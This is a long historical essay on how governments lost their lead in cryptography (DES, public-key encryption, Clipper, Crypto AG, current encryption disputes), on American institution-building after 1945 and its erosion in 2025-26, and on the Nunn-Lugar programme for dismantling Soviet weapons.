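Venona was an American programme to decrypt Soviet messages. The Soviets used one-time pads, which are unbreakable if each page is used only once, but during the war they issued some pages in duplicate. The US Army's codebreakers worked on the wartime messages from 1943, and by the end of the decade they had helped to identify Klaus Fuchs and other Soviet spies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation kept the decrypts out of court and looked for confessions or other evidence, much as the British had sent aircraft to find ships they already knew about from Ultra.

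This caution could not protect the work from William Weisband, a linguist at the codebreakers' headquarters who was passing information to Moscow. In 1948 the Soviet Union replaced the ciphers that the Americans were reading. The codebreakers continued to study the old messages until 1980, but they could not read the new ones. Weisband never admitted spying, and prosecutors never charged him with it.

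Ultra also had an informant, John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley and in 1943 was handing decrypts to the Soviet embassy in London. His spying did not end British access to German messages, because the Soviet Union, like Britain, wanted Germany to lose.

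## How governments lost their lead in cryptography

Britain kept Ultra secret after 1945 partly because other governments went on using machines like Enigma. By 1970 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ had a much broader advantage, because they knew far more about ciphers than any company or university. American law classed cipher equipment as munitions, so manufacturers needed a licence to export it. The United States also secretly influenced the machines that many foreign governments bought. By 2000, anyone with a web browser could use encryption that, as far as outsiders know, no agency could break directly.

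### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, was one of the world's leading makers of cipher machines. A secret CIA history, described by the National Security Archive, traces American influence over the company to a "handshake deal" between its founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, each owned half of the company from 12 June 1970. They rigged its machines so that they could easily read the messages encrypted on them. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

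Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring write that Crypto AG sold to over sixty countries, and that almost none of its employees knew who owned it. The Soviet Union and China were not customers, so the operation mainly exposed smaller states. Even so, Gizmodo, citing the CIA's history, reports that it supplied about 40% of the foreign government communications that American intelligence intercepted in the 1980s, and 90% of those that West Germany intercepted. The figures come from the CIA, which was proud of the operation, but they suggest how much a government could gain from controlling its rivals' supplier.

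### The Data Encryption Standard

Commercial demand began to erode the lead in 1971, when Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to protect messages from its cash machines. IBM adapted a cipher called Lucifer. Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) was looking for a single cipher to protect the American government's unclassified data, and asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates. The NBS chose IBM's design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

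*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), the NSA's declassified internal history, describes a split within the agency over whether to help with a public cipher. Some worried that a good one might spread to the governments the NSA was listening to. Others argued that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading foreign ones. After the second group won, officials saw that a single dominant standard might also drive out competitors and leave the NSA fewer ciphers to worry about.

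The NSA and IBM then settled on a key of 56 bits, each a 0 or a 1. This gives about 72 million billion (2⁵⁶) possible keys, and removing a bit halves the work of trying them all. Johnson calls the length a compromise, and in a fuller release of his text he writes that the NSA had wanted 48 bits and IBM 64. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the NSA "convinced IBM" that a shorter key was sufficient.

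At an NBS workshop in 1976, officials said their existing computers would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then take six months to ten years to finish the search. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, the eight tables that DES uses to scramble a message in each of sixteen rounds. IBM had changed the tables after talking to the NSA and would not fully explain why. Coppersmith (1994), one of the tables' designers, finally revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that their secret purpose was to resist an attack that nobody had published when they were designed.

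The attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, uses pairs of messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. DES mixes the key into both messages in the same way, so comparing them cancels out the key's effect and lets the attacker follow the difference into the tables without knowing the key. If a table turns a given input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the pattern may persist through all sixteen rounds and reveal part of the key.

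IBM's designers therefore made sure that no output difference would occur more than a quarter of the time. They also arranged the tables so that any pattern had to pass through at least 1.6 tables per round on average, or 25 in all. A given pattern then had at most about a 1 in 4²⁵ chance of surviving, or one in a million billion.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli researchers, began to work out differential cryptanalysis publicly in 1988. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Breaking the full sixteen-round version required more than 100 trillion chosen messages encrypted on the target's own machine, which made the attack impractical.

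IBM had known the method by 1974, so this secret lead lasted about fifteen years. Coppersmith says that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have weakened America's advantage over other countries. The Senate committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design. DES still suited the agency fairly well, because it had no shortcut for a clever outsider to find, but its key was short enough that anyone who could afford a large enough machine could break it.

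Publishing DES also gave academics a serious cipher to attack, when they had seen few before. The NSA probably wanted this effect less. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NBS's successor, NIST, credits DES with starting the open study of encryption algorithms and says that a generation of codebreakers learned their trade on it.

### Agreeing on a key in public

DES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so two people have to share a secret key before they can communicate. Governments sent keys by courier, which was impractical for companies with thousands of customers. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University solved this problem in November 1976.

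In their method, two people, usually called Alice and Bob, openly agree on a prime number and a base, here 23 and 5. They calculate with remainders after division by 23.

- Alice picks a secret number, 6. She calculates 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8, and sends Bob the 8.
- Bob picks the secret number 15. The remainder of 5¹⁵ is 19, and he sends Alice the 19.
- Alice raises Bob's 19 to her secret power, 6, and gets a remainder of 2.
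- Bob raises Alice's 8 to his secret power, 15, and also gets 2.

Both now have the key 2, which neither of them sent. They get the same answer because each has in effect calculated 5 to the power of 6 × 15. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and has to work out which power of 5 gives 8 or 19. That takes at most 22 attempts with a prime this small. If the prime is hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer can still calculate the powers quickly, but nobody has published a practical way for it to reverse the calculation.

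The exchange does not verify either party's identity, so an impostor could agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob. Digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman also proposed, can prevent this. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a practical system for both encryption and signatures, known as RSA. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but reading it requires a private key that an outsider could calculate only by factoring a very large number. The NSA later used the technique to exchange keys between the government's secure telephones.

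American taxpayers had funded much of this research. Hellman had a grant from the National Science Foundation, and the Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for the work on RSA.

### GCHQ's earlier discovery

British government scientists had found the same ideas first. In 1969 James Ellis of GCHQ read a wartime Bell Labs paper about a way to hide a telephone call, in which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it. The paper made him think that two people might communicate securely without first sharing a secret, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. He wrote a secret report in 1970. Clifford Cocks described a version of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson described a version of the Diffie-Hellman exchange in 1974. GCHQ called the idea "non-secret encryption" and did not officially disclose it until 1997.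 According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie accepted that the British scientists had invented it in parallel.

GCHQ made little use of the discovery. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, explains that its scientists did not see it as a way to manage keys and did not think of digital signatures. An army already has couriers and a chain of command to distribute its keys. The method was much more valuable to strangers doing business with each other, whom GCHQ did not serve.

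Even a more imaginative agency would have had little time to use its lead. Academics caught up with Cocks in four years and Williamson in two, far sooner than they did with IBM on differential cryptanalysis. This was probably because businesses needed a way to exchange keys, while few people outside government had a cipher worth attacking until DES appeared. GCHQ also had reason not to encourage others to use the method, since doing so would have revealed it and made their messages harder for GCHQ to read.

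### Warnings and voluntary review

In April 1977 two NSA officials asked the National Science Foundation for some control over research grants in cryptography. The Foundation let the NSA comment on the technical merits of proposals but refused to let it control which ones received funding.

That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that publishing many of the papers without government approval might break arms export law. He used plain paper and did not mention his employer, but a journalist at *Science* soon identified it. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone. Johnson agrees, but adds that the NSA was already considering using export law in the same way.

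Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA at almost the same time, and a committee of senior staff gave him three options. One was to do nothing, because any public discussion might prompt other countries, especially in the Third World, to buy better cipher machines. The same reasoning was behind Ultra's cover stories, and it applied especially while Crypto AG's customers trusted their equipment.

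Inman first tried legislation. An NSA lawyer drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive research for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for violators. Congress never seriously considered it. He then negotiated directly with academics and began to speak in public, which no NSA director had done before. He and the academics agreed that a panel with a minority of NSA members would review papers that researchers chose to submit. Hellman, who had been one of the agency's leading critics, voted for the plan.

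The panel asked for very few changes. Voluntary review prevented open conflict between the NSA and the universities but did little to slow the spread of ideas. The agency's influence over DES was declining too. In 1987 it proposed a more sophisticated replacement, but the banks had already paid for DES equipment and asked it to keep the existing standard.

### Clipper, export limits and the key-search machine

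In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed it around a secret cipher with an 80-bit key. The government would hold a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies. During a call, the chip also transmitted a block of data containing its identity and an encrypted copy of the key to that call. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key and use them to recover the key to the call.

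In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could get round this. The receiving chip checked the block with a code of only 16 bits, so a user could expect to find a false block that it accepted after about 65,000 tries. The call would then be encrypted, but the police could not unlock it. Clipper was voluntary, and foreign buyers had reason to avoid a telephone whose calls the American government could unlock. Few people bought one, and the government soon abandoned the chip.

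Export limits on encryption lasted longer. For much of the 1990s, the U.S. government readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, so American companies often sold a weaker version abroad than at home. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

DES fell next. In 1997 a network of computers found a 56-bit key in about five months. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $130,000 that needed 4.5 days on average. Nine of them could have searched every key in a day for about $1.2 million, a small fraction of the $72 million that had seemed an alarming forecast in 1976. Applied to other key lengths, the same speed gives these results:

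| Key length | Where it appeared | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | export limit | 6 seconds |
| 48 bits | the NSA's reported preference for DES | 25 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's reported preference for DES | 3 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper | 200,000 years |
| 128 bits | strong browsers of the 1990s | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

Later in 1998 the government raised the general export limit to 56-bit keys, which a civil liberties group had just shown it could break. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to private users in most countries after a single technical review.

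### Why the controls ended

The methods did not stay secret because different groups invented them independently. The NSA could influence American grants and conferences, but it could not stop several groups from working on the same problem, and the GCHQ case shows how soon a second group could succeed. However, Diffie and Hellman published 23 years before the government relaxed its export rules, so something else must explain when it relaxed them.

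Commercial demand is the best explanation. Banks had made DES hard to replace, and in the 1990s online shopping gave far more companies a reason to want strong encryption. These companies also had more influence in Congress than academics did. Foreign supply strengthened their case against export limits, which mainly hurt domestic companies if customers can buy the product elsewhere. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 products across 33 countries. The figure does not show how many were foreign or how good they were, but it makes it hard to believe that American licences still controlled the market.

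The courts probably mattered less than campaigners suggest. Officials had told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish a cipher program, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that the Constitution protected computer code as speech. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules violated this protection. The court then withdrew their opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. Bernstein's suit gave officials another reason to relax the rules, but no final ruling forced them to.

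In 1997 NIST opened a public competition for a cipher to replace DES, and in 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians. The NSA later approved this cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, for top secret information.

### How the agencies kept their access

The agencies kept reading messages after they lost their lead in cryptography. Crypto AG yielded the most intelligence in the 1980s, after academics had published public-key encryption and RSA. Its customers kept buying rigged machines because they trusted a Swiss supplier, so the published advances did not protect them.

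In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that described many other methods. The NSA obtained data from internet companies under court orders, and with GCHQ it tapped the unencrypted links between some companies' data centres. It also broke into computers to read messages before encryption or after decryption. Among other things, one programme costing about $250 million a year covertly influenced the design of commercial products.

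The documents also revived an old suspicion about a standard for generating random numbers that NIST had adopted in 2006. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output, and therefore the keys generated from it. After the disclosures, NIST advised against using the standard and later withdrew it. Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out the danger in 2007, a year after its adoption, whereas the outsiders who wrongly suspected the DES tables in the 1970s needed well over a decade to find out what they were for.

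The agencies therefore lost their monopoly on cryptographic knowledge but kept much of their access to communications. That access depends on weaknesses that companies can repair once they know about them. After 2013 Google encrypted the links between its data centres, and by 2016 WhatsApp had given all its users end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. An agency can still break into one person's telephone, but breaking into everyone's is much harder.

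### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Governments increasingly try to get this access by law. According to press reports noted in an Investigatory Powers Tribunal judgment, the British government secretly ordered Apple in January 2025 to keep its users' data available in readable form. The order concerned cloud backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature for which Apple holds no keys. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the next month. Court documents reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* showed that the order would have covered customers worldwide.

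Britain dropped this demand after months of American pressure, then issued another that did not apply to American users. Henrys reported in *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted* that Apple challenged the new order in July 2026. In November the tribunal ruled that the government must confirm it had served Apple with an order, but need not confirm all the details. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* reports that a final hearing is expected in 2027. Until then the order stands and British customers remain without the feature.

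In the European Union the dispute is about scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan even end-to-end encrypted services. Mondaq's *Chat Control* reports that the European Parliament opposed this in 2023 and that Denmark, then chairing the Council of member governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning in October 2025. A temporary law passed in July 2026 allows companies to scan voluntarily until April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

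By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally left such messages out of the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagreed about the rest. Rudl reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) that Parliament wanted to allow scanning only of specific targets and only with a judge's approval, which the Commission and the Council opposed. The next talks were due on 8 December.

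## Building institutions while dominant after 1945

The American lead in cryptography disappeared because outsiders discovered the same methods. The economic lead of 1945 was much larger and faded more slowly. With about 6% of the world's people, the United States had roughly half of world manufacturing, a third of world exports and $20 billion of the $33 billion in gold that governments held. Much of this lead existed only because the war had ruined other economies, so it was bound to shrink as they rebuilt. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that by 1950 the American share of total world output was about 27%.

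American officials expected this recovery and paid for some of it. They also used the years of dominance to set up organisations that might keep working afterwards. Their plan for an atomic energy authority failed, but between 1944 and 1951 they led the founding of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and several alliances in Asia.

### Ikenberry's theory of lock-in

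The main theory of how such institutions prolong an advantage comes from *After Victory*, by the political scientist Ikenberry (2000). A state that wins a great war receives a "windfall" of power. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or try to build an order that they accept. The third choice offers the most in the long run, but weaker states have good reason to be wary. The leader may abandon them, or exploit them once they depend on it. If they expect its power to decline, they may also get a better deal by waiting.

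Here the strong state faces the commitment problem, because it has to make its promises believable. In Ikenberry's account, it accepts rules that limit how it can use its power and gives weaker states a say in decisions. Democracies find this easier because foreign governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials. In return, the weaker states accept the leader's position. Governments, armies and companies then organise themselves around the rules, which makes leaving harder every year. When the leader's advantage has shrunk, the other states could demand new terms, but by then they would lose too much by overturning the old ones.

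Some invented numbers show what this requires. Suppose the leader and the other states divide 100 in each of two periods, and the leader is dominant only in the first:

| | Leader now | Leader later | Others now | Others later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institutions | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Institutions | 70 | 55 | 30 | 45 |

The leader gives up 10 now to gain 15 later, which is worthwhile if it values a later gain at more than two-thirds of an equal gain today. The others gain 10 now and lose 15 later, so they should agree only if they value the future at less than two-thirds of the present. A deal therefore needs a patient leader and partners in urgent need, which fairly describes 1945. A deal is easier to reach if the order also makes everyone richer. If the order adds 10 to what the others get later, they lose only 5 in that period and should accept however patient they are.

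In the second period, lock-in has to keep the others in the order. Without the extra 10, they could get 60 by leaving and only 45 by staying, so they will stay only if leaving also causes them losses of more than 15. The former leader has the least reason to leave, because it would fall from 55 to 40 if the order collapsed.

Ikenberry writes that the United States tried to lock other states into the postwar institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". He accepts that the Cold War makes his theory hard to test, because fear of the Soviet Union would have held the allies together anyway. He relies heavily on the period after 1991, when that fear had gone but NATO and the other institutions survived.

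### Bretton Woods

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire to agree on international monetary rules. Each country would fix the value of its currency, keep it within 1% of that value, and consult the International Monetary Fund before changing it. The United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, so they could hold dollars as a reserve in place of gold.

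A member's votes in the IMF depended mostly on its quota, the amount it paid in. Each member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota. The American quota was $2.75 billion out of $8.8 billion, which would have given the United States 28% of the votes if all 44 countries had joined. The Soviet Union signed but never joined, which raised the American share to about 32%. Amending the rules required 80% of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment on its own.

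The United States accepted fewer limits than its partners wanted. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, had proposed a clearing union that would put pressure on countries with trade surpluses as well as those with deficits. The union might have obliged the United States, the main surplus country, to lend more than $20 billion. The American negotiators limited their country's liability to its quota, the amount it subscribed to the IMF. They conceded that other countries could restrict purchases from a country whose currency had become scarce, but the IMF never used this clause, even when all of Europe was short of dollars.

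Washington also found that it could demand too much. It lent Britain $3.75 billion on the condition that Britain let foreigners exchange pounds for dollars from July 1947. So many did that Britain suspended convertibility after five weeks. The main European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958, so the system worked as designed for little more than a decade.

By then it was in difficulty. The world needed more dollars as trade grew, but every dollar a foreign government held was a claim on the same stock of gold. That stock fell from nearly $25 billion in 1949 to about $10 billion in 1971, far less than foreign governments could have demanded. On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10% surcharge on imports, without consulting the IMF. He lifted the surcharge in December after the other main economies agreed to raise the value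 of their currencies. By March 1973 they had given up fixed rates against the dollar.

The United States had broken the central promise of the system, to exchange dollars for gold, when keeping it became expensive, and no institution could stop it. Yet much of its advantage survived. The dollar still makes up more than half of the world's foreign exchange reserves. The American share of IMF votes has fallen to about 16.5%, but as it fell the members raised the majority needed for the most important decisions from 80% to 85%, so the United States kept its veto. When governments agreed in 2010 to give China and other growing economies more votes, they had to wait five years for Congress to approve the change. China still has only about 6% of the votes, though it has about a sixth of the world economy. The IMF voting rules are the clearest example of lock-in in the American record, and they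 did not depend on the United States keeping its promise about gold.

### The Marshall Plan

In June 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall offered Europe money for recovery if its governments would draw up a joint programme. Over the next four years the United States provided about $13 billion, mostly in grants, which cost it a little over 1% of its output each year. *The Marshall Plan*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that many consider the aid one of America's most effective programmes of its kind, and that it also increased American trade with Europe and influence there.

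Governments that took Marshall Plan aid promised to stabilise their currencies, balance their budgets and reduce barriers to trade with one another. They sold much of the aid to their own citizens as food, fuel and machinery, and had to put local currency of equal value into a special account. They could spend this money only with American approval. Britain used most of it to pay off public debt. In 1948, American officials delayed releasing France's funds to press for tighter budgets.

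The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen concluded that Marshall Plan aid was too small to have raised growth much by financing investment. A rough calculation supports them. The aid was about 2.5% of the recipients' national income each year. If all of it had gone into additional investment, and each dollar invested had raised annual output by 20 cents, growth would have been half a percentage point faster. After four years, output would have been about 2% higher than without the aid, while actual output rose by around a third.

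DeLong and Eichengreen call the Marshall Plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning aid in return for economic reform. Governments in 1947 were rationing goods and controlling prices, and removing the controls risked a fight over who would bear the cost. The aid gave governments more to share out while they removed the controls, and its conditions strengthened the politicians who already wanted to remove them.

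It is hard to tell how much of this reform the plan caused. The historian Alan Milward argued that recovery was already under way and that the Americans could not rebuild Europe to their own design. The slump of 1947 was mostly German, with industrial output in the western zones at about a third of its 1938 level. The occupying powers reformed the German currency under their own authority. Still, American influence over policy seems to explain the plan's achievements better than the money alone does.

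The European Payments Union fits Ikenberry's theory especially well. It helped its members trade with one another while they kept out many American goods, and in 1950 the United States put $350 million into it. The United States was funding this discrimination against its own exporters in the hope of gaining stronger allies and open markets later. Members had lifted most of the restrictions by the early 1960s.

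### Why Europe asked for NATO

European governments wanted an American military commitment before Washington was ready to give one. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, began to press for a western alliance in January 1948. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia the next month, and in March Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact, but their combined forces could not have stopped the Soviet army. These governments also remembered that the United States had withdrawn from Europe after the First World War, and France wanted protection against a revived Germany.

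Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member has to take only "such action as it deems necessary". American senators had insisted that the treaty should not commit the United States to war automatically. After twenty years, any member could leave on one year's notice.

The United States made the stronger commitment by stationing soldiers in Europe. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman sent four more divisions and appointed Dwight Eisenhower to command the allied forces. Within a few years, more than 400,000 American troops were in Europe. A Soviet attack would have killed many of them, so it was hard to believe that a president would stay out of the war.

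Trachtenberg (2025), in *The “Rules-Based International Order”*, tests Ikenberry's theory against this history. He accepts that NATO made the American commitment more permanent than a promise to West Germany alone would have, but he finds little evidence that the alliance restrained American power. The United States set up its own military command in Europe so that it could act without the allies, and was prepared to do so during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962. Charles de Gaulle thought NATO disguised American control instead of restraining it.

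The allies could still refuse American demands. In late 1950 the United States threatened to withhold combat troops unless they accepted rapid German rearmament, but it had to back down. West Germany did the most to defeat the plan, although it was not yet independent or a member of NATO. Trachtenberg concludes that the United States gave way because it needed the Europeans against the Soviet Union. On the evidence of this case he is probably right, since NATO can't have given a voice to a country outside it. But countries with a voice in an institution usually have political weight outside it too, and Ikenberry's theory requires only that the Europeans expected to be heard.

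### Power, coercion and a single bloc

Trachtenberg also doubts that anyone designed this order. Franklin Roosevelt wanted four powers, including the Soviet Union, to police a world in which all other countries had disarmed, and told Vyacheslav Molotov that they could blockade and then bomb a country that threatened the peace. Trachtenberg thinks peace in Europe came from an eventual understanding with Moscow based on respect for its power. He also plays down the trade rules, citing the economist Douglas Irwin's finding that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 did not noticeably speed up liberalisation in its first decade. Ikenberry concedes in Democracy Journal's *A World of Our Making* that the turn to building a liberal order was "not entirely deliberate". This criticism weakens the case for crediting American leaders with foresight more than it weakens the idea of lock-in,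 because a country with a lead can create lasting institutions without a plan.

The Suez crisis of 1956 supports the argument from power more directly. Britain and France invaded Egypt against American wishes, and investors began to sell the pound. The United States blocked Britain's access to IMF money until Britain agreed to withdraw. The IMF had given the United States another way to pressure a close ally.

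Outside Europe and Japan, the United States often acted without mutual restraint. It helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and fought a long war in Vietnam. *Intellectuals Against Noticing* accuses writers such as Ikenberry of telling a selective history that disavows American imperialism. These cases don't refute Ikenberry's theory, which was about the industrial democracies, but they suggest that the United States restrained itself mainly where it needed willing partners.

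The order also covered only one bloc for most of its history. Moscow stayed out of the IMF, rejected Marshall aid and made Poland and Czechoslovakia reject it too. Michael McFaul writes in Literary Hub's *What Donald Trump’s Isolationism Means For America—and the World* (2025) that the system was free of serious competitors only after the Soviet collapse. The institutions that helped America's friends to recover did nothing to settle its dispute with its main rival, and may have hardened the division of Europe. They are therefore a less useful precedent for a leading country that needs its rival's agreement than for one that needs allies.

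### The tariffs and withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States began to leave the international order it had built, after decades of debate over whether rising powers would leave it. In April President Donald Trump imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country, well above the limits the United States had accepted in trade agreements. The World Trade Organization (WTO) could do little, because the United States had blocked appointments to its appeals body, leaving it unable to hear cases since 2019. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies. He threatened eight European allies with tariffs over his demand for Greenland, then dropped the threat.

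In the worked example, a leader whose advantage has faded should be the last to leave. One explanation for what happened is that American officials no longer believed the order favoured them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in January 2025 that other countries were using it against the United States. Another explanation is impatience, since a president gains from a tariff during his term, while his successors bear most of the loss of trust.

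Or the lead may have faded less than the theory supposes. The historian Robert Kagan argues, in an essay summarised in Meduza's *Трамп разрушает прежний мир — и возвращает его в XIX век* (2026), that the United States could have kept the order going and chose to stop. The allies' behaviour partly supports him. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States and promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Its trade commissioner said that security and Ukraine were part of the calculation. This seems to fit Trachtenberg's account, in which the Europeans defer because they fear what Washington might do, much better than the idea of a bargain among partners who limit one another.

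The firmest limits on Trump came from American law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used to impose most of the 2025 tariffs did not authorize them. The same day he announced a 10% tariff under another law, which limits it to 150 days unless Congress extends it. A 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. But Trump could still refuse to defend an ally, because Article 5 lets each member decide how to respond.

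Advantage also seems to have influenced which institutions the United States chose to leave. The January list did not include the IMF or the World Bank, where the United States has the most votes and can veto major changes.

Ikenberry told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that the order's collapse had become more likely, though he called its institutions "very hard to kill". He expects other members to keep them running and thinks a later American government could rejoin. But those members now know that American voters might elect another president like Trump, and he thinks they won't trust American promises again until Congress limits what a president can do by executive order. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, likewise argues that countries other than the major powers must do more, whether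 they want to preserve the order or replace it.

So far lock-in has held better among the other members than in the United States, which built the system. Few of those members copied the American tariffs, and in late 2025 the WTO estimated that nearly three-quarters of world trade still followed its basic terms.

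## Dismantling Soviet weapons after the Cold War

When the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, the United States gained its biggest lead over its old rival since the atomic monopoly, and this time the rival was asking for help. Krauthammer (1990) had argued in *The Unipolar Moment* that the world had one superpower and would not have another for a generation or so. In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* (2002), he concluded he had been too cautious.

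Much of this power was useless against the most urgent danger, which came from Soviet weakness. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, put the Soviet stockpile at 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear warheads. A secret CIA list from September 1991 located 3,429 long-range warheads in republics outside Russia (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016, *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*). The Soviet system had relied on secret police and on isolating its specialists, so individual sites lacked the protection that American ones had. By the end of July 1993, the Russian government had not paid that month's salaries at its two main weapons laboratories. Two years later, a member of the Russian parliament warned that nuclear specialists were "driven to desperation".

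Cheney pointed out on television in December 1991 that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their warheads, they could lose 250. As far as anyone knows, they lost none. Blanton and Savranskaya give much of the credit to the aid programme that Congress had just approved. The dates don't support this for the first year, when the army moved thousands of warheads before the United States had spent much of the money.

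### Withdrawing tactical weapons without a treaty

Tactical weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, were the easiest to lose because they were small and widely scattered. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical warheads and take tactical weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. On 5 October Mikhail Gorbachev announced largely matching steps, and in January 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin added further cuts. By early May the army had brought the tactical warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan back to Russia.

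The two governments signed no agreement and sent no inspectors, so they avoided the dispute that had blocked the Baruch Plan, over who should act first. Bush could safely go first because he was giving up weapons he no longer wanted. American nuclear artillery in Europe could reach only Germany and its neighbours, which were no longer enemies, and both sides kept thousands of long-range warheads.

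The United States never learned how many warheads Russia destroyed. American officials think Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical nuclear weapons. In 2023, Russia announced that it had moved some of them to Belarus.

American money played almost no part in these withdrawals. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (July 1992) reported that officials had not yet assigned most of the first $400 million to specific projects. No warhead went missing that year, and the Russian army probably deserves most of the credit.

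### How the Nunn-Lugar programme worked

In November 1991, Congress passed a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar as part of *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991). It let the president move up to $400 million from the defence budget to help the Soviet Union and its successors transport, store and destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons. Before helping a country, he had to certify that it was committed to six conditions, including spending substantial sums of its own, letting Americans verify the destruction, keeping material from old warheads out of new ones, and respecting human rights. Congress also wanted him to seek repayment in oil or minerals where he could.

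The Senate approved the plan by 86 votes to 8. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* recounts that opponents called it foreign aid and argued that it would free Moscow to spend its own money on new weapons. Supporters replied that the United States was paying for its own security.

Each recipient government first had to sign an "umbrella agreement" that settled the legal status of American staff and the customs rules for their equipment. Officials then agreed on a specific task with the relevant ministry, such as destroying the missiles at one base. The Pentagon usually hired an American contractor, which brought in machinery and employed local firms, so little cash passed through the recipient government. American teams later checked how the recipients were using the equipment. In 2001 GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* found that at least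 95% of the aid was going where it should, as far as anyone could tell with the agreed access.

The American effort to help dismantle Soviet weapons went much more slowly than Congress had expected, because American agencies had to coordinate with one another and the Russians were secretive and suspicious. In March 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence, Yevgeny Primakov, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian nuclear weapons in order to bring them under American control, though he still thought some agreements could benefit both sides. Spending on the effort rose sharply only in the mid-1990s.

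### The tally and the cost

The last full count of what the programme eliminated, DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), comes from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and runs to 31 May 2013:

| | Former Soviet total, about 1994 | Eliminated or deactivated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| ICBMs | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| ICBM silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
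| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
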